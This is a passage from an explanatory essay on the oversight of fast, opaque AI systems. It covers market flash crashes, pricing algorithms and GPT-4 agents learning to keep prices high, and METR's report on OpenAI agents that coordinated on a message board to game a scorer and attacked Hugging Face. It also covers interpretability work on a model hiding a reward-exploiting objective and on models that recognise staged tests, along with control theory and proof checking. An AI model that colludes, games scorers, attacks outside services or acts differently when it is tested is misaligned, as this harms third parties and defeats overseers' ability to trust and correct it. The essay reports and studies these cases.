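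The team's preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports that price jumps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of jumps longer than a second followed a power law, in which big moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion, as was already known from slower markets. This pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter jumps. For crashes, the breakdown began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to see that her king is in checkmate. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines only.

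Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same few strategies. They used a model with $N$ traders, each of whom looks at the last $m$ price movements. The number of truly different strategies is $2^{m+1}$, and what matters is the number of strategies per trader,

$\eta = \dfrac{2^{m+1}}{N}$

A program that has to act within milliseconds cannot consider much history, so $m$ is small. With $m = 3$ there are 16 strategies, so among 100 traders about six use each strategy and act as a group without having agreed to. When strategies are scarce ($\eta$ below 1), price swings grow in proportion to $N$, so four times as many traders produce swings four times as large. When strategies are plentiful, the swings grow roughly with the square root of $N$, so the same increase in traders only about doubles them.

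Later work on such events casts doubt on how much of this comes from programs reacting to each other. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases. One large order alone can push a price through ten steps if few other traders have offers near the current price. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) also found that liquidity, the supply of such offers, plays a dominant role.

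This alternative also explains why the ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues compared the jumps to tiny cracks in an aircraft that precede a larger break, but large orders are more likely in a financial crisis, so the crisis may have caused the jumps. The 18,520 events are therefore good evidence that markets move too fast for anyone to step in, but much weaker evidence of loops between machines.

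### Learning not to compete

The sellers of the fly book had written their rules themselves. Other pricing programs learn what to charge, and economists worry that they may learn to keep prices high as a cartel would, although nobody told them to. The best-known demonstration is by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who used a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for every price $a$ it could charge in every situation $s$, such as the prices of the last round, and updates the score after each sale:

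$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,Q(s,a) + \lambda\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\lambda$ is the speed of learning and $\delta$ is the weight given to later profits. Because of the last term, a price cut that earns more today but provokes the rival gets a lower score. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the result, such programs can learn to charge more than competition would allow.

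The profits in a simple market show why this happens. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same simulated market as Calvano, in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Their demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose | 33.7 |
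| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

A firm that undercuts its rival makes a one-time gain of about 7. If the rival answers with a price war that cuts both prices to 1.47, the firm loses about 11 in each round of the war. Two firms that expect this from each other can keep prices high without communicating.

Some economists doubted that this problem would occur in practice, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training to learn to keep prices high, and competitors can easily exploit them. Fish and colleagues therefore replaced them with language models, which need no such training. In each of 300 rounds, two GPT-4 models each received the recent prices, their own sales and profits, and their notes from the previous round, and then set a price. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, and the models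 could communicate only through their prices. Prices soon settled above the competitive level.

Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. With a version that stressed profit again, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. With a version that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were much lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more, so the notes were affecting the price. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

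*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested a market in which language models acted as firms and decided how much of several goods to sell. The models divided the goods among themselves instead of competing for all of them.

A sceptic could say that the programs followed their instructions, since high prices do maximise long-run profit, and that shrewd managers do the same. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with higher cognitive skills favoured keeping prices up. The simulated markets are also far simpler than real ones, where new competitors can enter and customers can change their habits. Another study that Fish and colleagues cite found that real firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but a program that is good at judging what customers will pay could have the same effect.

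Regulators have started to respond. Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, pointed to evidence that trading programs can cooperate without human involvement, to the benefit of a few sophisticated speculators. In 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice told an antitrust conference that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. Glad holds the company responsible even for outcomes that nobody in it chose, which gives it a reason to look for them in advance.

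### Agents that found each other

Unlike pricing programs, which can influence each other only through prices, AI agents can write to each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

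The trouble began when people mistakenly set some impossible tasks and the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board, and soon they were giving each other work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, 9 had at some point worked on something that originated with that one agent. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

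Early on, the agents found a way to produce the answers that the automatic scorer would accept, but they assumed that it would also check how they had obtained them. Newcomers picked up this assumption from the board, and hundreds of agents worked on ways around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and METR thinks it was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. As with the fly book, each step followed from the one before, and nobody had planned the result.

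METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that it had noted any important removals. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called often unreliable. The agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and at least one refused to help because it judged the activity malicious. Proper isolation would have prevented the episode, but people cannot interrupt a loop they don't know about, and OpenAI believed that it had isolated the agents.

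### Are several agents better than one?

Controlled experiments show that connecting agents often makes them perform worse, so not every new link adds to the worry about AI that outperforms humans. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In the first kind, the members worked separately and a program joined their results together. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, a coordinating agent gave out the work and checked it, and the fourth combined debate with coordination. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same overall limit on computation. The table shows how the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team differed from that of a single agent.

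| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, but in Minecraft each step in making an object depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Because the budget was fixed, every message about who should do what left less for the work.

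Mistakes also spread differently depending on how a team was organised. Kim and colleagues reported that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but by 4.4 when a coordinator did. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

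Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, noted that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter correction, and tested the rule on customer service. They compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. When the same model played every customer, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average and never did better, even where the rule predicted that it would. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as much text to do so. The team did better, by 10 points, only in one case in which a different model played the customers. The comparison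 was somewhat unfair to the team, because its planning agent could not see the exact specifications of the tools that another agent had to use.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for questions that require several steps of reasoning. With equal budgets for thinking, a single agent did at least as well as a team, unless it had trouble using all the information it was given. The teams in many earlier reports may therefore have succeeded because they used more computation.

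These results are compatible with METR's. An equal budget is the right condition for a company that wants to know whether a team is worth the money, but each agent on the message board had its own budget, so the group could waste most of its effort and still get further than any member. Trying out hundreds of ways to fool a scorer is also easy to divide, more like the financial analysis than the Minecraft recipes. Connecting agents therefore does not make them more capable at every task, but even a badly organised group can do what a single agent cannot when the task suits it and computing power is plentiful.

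## Why people cannot follow how the systems decide

The sellers of the fly book used rules that anyone could follow, but even an engineer who has all of a neural network's weights may not understand how it decides. There are also more ordinary reasons people cannot follow an algorithm. Sometimes when they call one incomprehensible, they mean only that they have not been allowed to see it.

### Secrecy, training and scale

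In a 2016 article, *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people cannot understand how algorithms make decisions: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason.

A bank may keep its credit formula secret to prevent competitors from copying it or applicants from gaming it. The remedy is disclosure, which some laws already require in the form of a right to an explanation. Where publishing the formula would do harm, an independent auditor can inspect it in confidence.

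Even if the bank publishes its program, most applicants cannot read it. Schools could teach more people to read code, but an applicant can also rely on someone who already can, as shareholders rely on accountants to read a balance sheet.

Even a skilled engineer with full access to a system faces this mismatch between how it decides and how people reason. In Burrell's example of a spam filter, a person recognises a fraudulent email by its story, perhaps about a dead prince's fortune, while the filter adds up numerical weights for single words, many of them innocent. A large network may combine thousands of such small signals in ways that no language has a word for. One remedy is to use a simpler model where doing so loses little accuracy. Another is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

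Removing one source of opacity may leave the others in place. For example, a company that publishes its model's billions of weights is no longer keeping them secret, but an applicant assessed by the model still cannot understand how it reached its decision.

### Purpose, reasons and prediction

People can understand a system by knowing its purpose, knowing the reasons for one of its decisions, or being able to predict what it will do. They can have one kind of understanding without the others, as with a chess program. Everybody knows that the program's purpose is to win, and even a beginner can predict that it will beat a grandmaster. When it plays a strange move, a strong player can often work out the reason afterwards. But nobody can reliably predict its moves without playing as well as it does, because anyone who could predict them could also play them.

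The kind of understanding people need depends on what they want to do. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reason for it. A regulator who wants to know how the bank will treat future applicants needs predictions, which she may get by testing the model on invented applicants without learning why it decides as it does. Wiener's factory owner chose his machine's purpose himself, but went bankrupt because he did not foresee the result.

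### Three features in two numbers

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, or a vector. A single number usually doesn't stand for one thing, such as an applicant's income, because a network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction instead of its own number. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes networks much harder to read.

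The smallest interesting case has three features and two numbers. The features are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$

The network's state is the sum of the vectors of all active features. To measure a feature's strength, one multiplies the state by that feature's vector, number by number, and adds the results. Multiplying a vector by itself in this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5. The network can then set negative values to zero, a simple step that many networks already perform.

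| Active features | State | Readouts for 1, 2 and 3 | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, both appear at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same state as if none were. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. Most things a language model has to represent rarely do. For example, few sentences concern both kidney failure and the rules of cricket.

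A person trying to read the network cannot always tell from a single number which feature is active. The first number in the state is −0.5 whether the active feature is 2 or 3. The whole state can also be read in more than one way. The state (0.5, 0.87) equals both $v_1 + v_2$ and $2v_1 + 2v_2 + v_3$, and she can choose between them only by assuming that as few features as possible are active. She knows the three directions in this example, but nobody has a list of the directions in a real model, so researchers have to discover the features and their directions together.

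### What researchers can read so far

The easiest method is to look for something specific. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports such a search in a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself. The researchers could accurately calculate many of the human chess concepts they tested from the network's internal numbers. So a system that learns without people does not necessarily end up with wholly alien ideas. But this kind of search finds only concepts that the researchers already have, and it may turn up information that the network contains but doesn't use.

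Circuit tracing, which Anthropic presented in 2025, works backwards from a single output. To undo the superposition, researchers first train a second program to rewrite the model's internal states in terms of a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output, and draw the result as a diagram. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, Anthropic used the method to trace hidden multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin".

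Each diagram explains one output, which is the kind of understanding an applicant would want, but it doesn't show what the model will do with a different question. Training the second program is expensive, and somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for. Anthropic's researchers said the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a cheaper method for finding out what a model is "thinking of" at a given moment. They nudge an internal state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and measure how this changes the state at the final layer, from which the model picks its next word. They do this at many positions in a thousand texts and take the average:

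$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$

Multiplying any later state by $J_\ell$ and translating the result into words gives a ranked list of what the state inclines the model to output, now or later. The researchers average over many texts to find what the model is disposed to output in general, beyond what it happens to output in one text.

In one test, a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and felt no pain. Before the model reached the user's question, the list contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 milligrams, the list contained "safe" and "maximum" instead.

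To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active ones while it worked. With heavy removal, accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Removal harmed its arithmetic much less when it wrote out the intermediate steps, presumably because the text then held information the model would otherwise have held internally. Even so, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it does, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was becoming a worse one.

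The most useful result for oversight comes from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" tended to appear among the 25 top-ranked words even when the model was only asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared there in a comparable model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew to look for those two words, and an auditor who didn't might have missed them in a list made up mostly of words such as "assistant" and "chat".

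This work also makes predictions from tests look less reliable. When the researchers gave a model staged scenarios to see how it would behave, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the list. When they removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. A regulator who had seen only the model's answers would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

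Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives an incomplete picture of the model. Usually about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states beyond what random directions would explain. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not show how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks depend on these representations.

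The removal experiments show that the 10% matters a great deal for reasoning, and much of the other 90% seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the figure does not mean that researchers understand a tenth of what the model does. But nobody can yet rule out that something important is happening in the other 90%, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective has to worry about that possibility.

### Explanations that fit opposite models

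Doctors and scientists often use a simpler kind of explanation called feature attribution. It gives each input a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output, such as +10 percentage points for a credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that common methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be useless for some of the questions people most want to answer.

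Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The first, completeness, requires that the contributions $\phi_j$ of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for this person, $f(x)$, and the average output for a comparison group:

$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$

The other property, linearity, applies to models that add up a separate score for each input. It requires each input's contribution to be the same as if that input's score were the whole model.

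A case with a single input shows the problem with these two properties. Suppose a model looks only at credit scores. It gives an applicant with a score of 600 a 60% chance of approval, and the average for all applicants is 50%. Completeness then requires the credit score's contribution to be +10 percentage points, whatever else the model does. The chance of approval could rise just above 600 in one such model and fall there in another, with higher chances at other scores keeping the second model's average at 50%. The applicant would get the same explanation in both cases, even though a slightly higher score would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second.

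Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. Imagine a rule that looks at the explanation and declares whether a higher score would help or hurt. Let $p$ be the rule's chance of being right when a higher score helps, and $q$ its chance when a higher score hurts, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$p + q \le 1$

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which adds up to the same total. The proof takes any two ways a model could behave for people very similar to the applicant, then adjusts the models' behaviour for everyone else until the explanations match. This works if the models are flexible enough, as even moderately large neural networks are, and if the comparison group includes at least one person who is not very similar to the applicant.

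To test whether networks trained on real data behave better than this worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on standard datasets and changed the inputs to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at showing whether an input should be raised or lowered and at showing whether it mattered at all. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the example sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

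In practice, people draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who inferred that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit because the criteria's contributions were near zero. Those criteria may be irrelevant, but researchers cannot establish that from the contributions alone.

Decisions are also hard to explain when two inputs rise and fall together, as salary and income tax do, because two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. If the bank retrains its model and the new version relies on the other input, a faithful ranking of the inputs must change too. A ranking that never changes must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this as a theorem, and a computer has checked the proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that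 a single group of related inputs can make standard attribution fail even for very simple functions, and proposes giving one number to the whole group instead. An explanation such as "income, however measured" may be less precise than the applicant hoped, but it can be correct.

For many purposes, it is simpler to test the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, the bank can enter a higher score and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing, which doesn't require understanding how the model works internally. It works best for specific questions because the number of possible inputs is so large. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, and a language model accepts any text.

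### Teaching grandmasters new chess

Kissinger feared that AI would reach results that human language and reason cannot explain. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have long played better than any person and it is fairly easy to check whether an idea works. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that only AlphaZero used and teach them to people.

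AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. For each position, the researchers compared the network's internal states along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one. They looked for a direction in those states that scored the preferred continuation higher at every step and had as few non-zero numbers as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept, meaning a possible idea behind a plan.

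The researchers wanted concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not yet acquired but could learn from examples, and choosing a suitable version to teach eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They also required each concept to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, whom the paper describes as current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Each player got three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

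| Player | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle that illustrates a new idea, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that the opponent would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the same square. The attack seems to waste time, but the pushed pawn weakens the opponent's king, so AlphaZero can give up its queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster missed this and, after seeing the calculations, called the move "clever". The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this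 concept to solving two of four.

The results are encouraging but small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If studying made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be 8 or more rises about once in 18 times. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average cannot have a standard error below about 0.32, calculated in the usual way. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of learning but much weaker than the reported standard error would suggest.

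A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group of players. The researchers did use a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may have improved simply because they realised that the puzzles called for strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength look for such moves anyway, and they call their study a proof of concept.

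The scoring may also have missed some of what players learned. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that in the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Outsiders cannot investigate this much further because AlphaZero's code and the players' individual answers remain confidential.

The study is evidence against the claim that people cannot understand anything a superhuman system has learned. It cannot show that they could understand all of it, because the researchers selected concepts that were teachable. The grandmasters learned from examples, without verbal explanations of the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but admit that this description may not fully capture it. The players mainly became somewhat better at predicting AlphaZero's moves,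 and few other people could have learned to do so from these examples. Everyone else would have to trust an expert who claims to understand such a system.

### Which opacity could last

Companies and lawmakers can end secrecy if they choose to. A lack of training is harder to overcome, but an applicant needs only one competent person to help her. Superposition is a technical problem. Researchers have made progress on it within a few years, and nothing in the three-feature example suggests that they must fail. The theorem about attribution is permanent, but it limits only one family of explanations, and the bank can avoid that limit by running the model again.

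The case for lasting opacity is stronger where a decision has no short explanation. A rule that answers yes or no for each of the million or so combinations of 20 binary inputs can take any of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ forms, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A page of 3,000 characters, with 100 possible characters in each place, allows only $10^{6000}$ different texts. Almost none of the possible rules therefore have an exact explanation that fits on a page, and no progress in interpretability will change that. But trained models differ from random rules because they learn from a world with a good deal of regularity, and often a short explanation that is right in most cases will do. Nobody knows how much of what the best models do can be explained this way. If a large part cannot, people will have to choose between explanations they can follow and explanations that are accurate.

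The systems also make decisions too fast for people to follow, and would do so even if every decision came with a short explanation. Spending ten seconds judging each decision of Anthropic's agents would already occupy thousands of people, and following an explanation usually takes longer.

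## Whether people can oversee what they do not understand

Control theory studies how one system keeps another within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained that an overseer with few possible responses, whether human or mechanical, cannot keep a system steady against many kinds of disturbance.

### The law of requisite variety

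Suppose that 64 different things can go wrong and an overseer has 8 possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However she matches responses to disturbances, she has to use at least one response for 8 or more of them, because 64 divided by 8 is 8. Those 8 disturbances then end in 8 different outcomes. Ashby called the number of different states a thing can take its variety. If $V$ is this number in bits (its logarithm to base 2), the law says

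$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}$

or $6 - 3 = 3$ bits in this example, which is 8 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, she would need all 64 responses.

A person who oversees thousands of AI agents with only two buttons, one to approve an action and one to refuse it, can use the same refusal to stop any number of different mistakes. The law's condition does not hold when she refuses, because the result is always that nothing happens, whichever mistake the agent was about to make. For the same reason, the exchange in Chicago could stop the flash crash without a separate remedy for each way in which prices can fall.

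The power to refuse an algorithm's action is a safeguard only where stopping is safe, as it is with a loan application but not with an aircraft in mid-air. The overseer also has to know when to refuse, as Wiener pointed out about off-switches. Being able to refuse is no use to her if harmful and harmless actions look the same to her.

### Must an overseer have a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) titled their paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If the title is right, nobody could control an AI system well without something like a mental model of it.

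The theorem itself is more modest. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, that is, by how unpredictable they are. They showed that among the regulators that make this as low as possible, the simplest always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. If a regulator sometimes chose one response and sometimes another, and the outcomes differed, it could make them more predictable by sticking to one. If the outcomes didn't differ, switching would be a needless complication. So there is a function

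$h: S \to R$

from the states of the system to the regulator's responses, and Conant and Ashby called this a model.

Critics object to the word "model". A thermostat's action is a function of the temperature, since it turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, but few people would say that it models the house. John Wentworth (2021) argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original result shows little more than that the best regulator need not act at random. He proved a stronger version for a regulator that has to store what it has observed before it learns which goal it will serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, the regulator's memory must hold everything its observations reveal about the system's state, which is much closer to what people mean by a model.

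The stronger version suits an overseer who doesn't know in advance what will go wrong. A simple rule may be enough for a single fixed goal, such as keeping an agent from spending more than $100.

### Control without understanding

One way people can control what they don't understand is through incentives. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can rely on an electrician who would lose his licence if the house burned down. Courts can give an AI company a similar reason to be careful by making it pay for the harm its systems do. Developers also shape the model itself through rewards in training, but these reinforce whatever the scorer measures, which may not be what the developers want. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how a scorer worked.

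Another way is to check a random sample. If a share $p$ of all actions is harmful and an inspector recognises harm when she sees it, her chance of finding at least one harmful action among $n$ is

$1 - (1-p)^n$

With 300 checks, she has a 95% chance of detecting a problem that affects one action in a hundred. If it affects one in a million, her chance is 0.03%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but is likely to miss rare disasters. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. The experiments on staged scenarios gave some reason to doubt this.

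Limiting what an agent can do works even against rare faults. A company can give an agent a payment card with a low limit, or let it read a database but not change it, and this caps the damage whatever the agent's reasons. But the limits also reduce the good the agent can do, and they work only if they hold. OpenAI, for example, wrongly believed that its agents were securely isolated.

The most promising way to oversee very capable systems relies on answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them without knowing how the system found them. Many useful tasks are harder to check. A programmer can test whether a program sorts a list correctly, but no number of such tests proves that it contains no hidden back door.

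### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

People have taken checking furthest in mathematics. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and checking a long proof by hand can take experts months. If the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, a small program called the kernel checks it instead. Epoch AI explains that people can then be confident that a solution is sound, so long as someone has formalised the problem correctly. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds that the proof must not contain "sorry", which marks a gap in Lean, and must use only the standard axioms.

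The person who relies on such a proof has to read the statement carefully, which may be only a few lines long even if the proof runs to 76,000. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 by convention, so 3 − 5 = 0. A statement with a minus sign may therefore be much easier to prove than the version the mathematician intended, and the kernel will accept the proof because it is correct for the statement as written.

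The kernel also does not check the article that goes with the code. In September 2026, OpenAI published an article on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean version was not a faithful translation. Some results in the code required stronger conditions than the same results in the article, so the computer had not checked everything claimed in the article. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

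Mathematicians can have good grounds to believe a result and still lack a correct account of why it is true. One response is to make it easier to compare the code version of a proof with the written one. *Unit* (2026) presents a checker meant to let a reader match each named definition and lemma in the code with one in the text. The reader must still judge whether the arguments correspond, because agreement between the checker's reports cannot establish that.

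### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The release tested how far this kind of checking can go. The manuscripts cover 372 problems or groups of related results, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

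About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 58%, readers have to rely on experts, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Repairs on this scale are normal in difficult mathematics, as Leech and colleagues point out, and 17 out of 722 is a small share.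 But the 17 include only manuscripts in which someone had found errors, and few people had probably read most of the 722 carefully.

By late November the share of manuscripts with Lean proofs was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished articles. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts found some of the texts very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

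Lean would have rejected a formal proof with the wrong sign. But it cannot check whether a result matters or who deserves credit for it. After OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results, all with Lean proofs, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Mathematics is also a favourable case because mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want proved. A bank cannot write a definition of treating an applicant fairly in Lean that everyone would accept. For most decisions, checking still depends on human judgement.

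### How well people check machines

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended responses. When the computer missed an event, these students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

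Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. The students already had such evidence, so more information would have helped only if they had looked at it.

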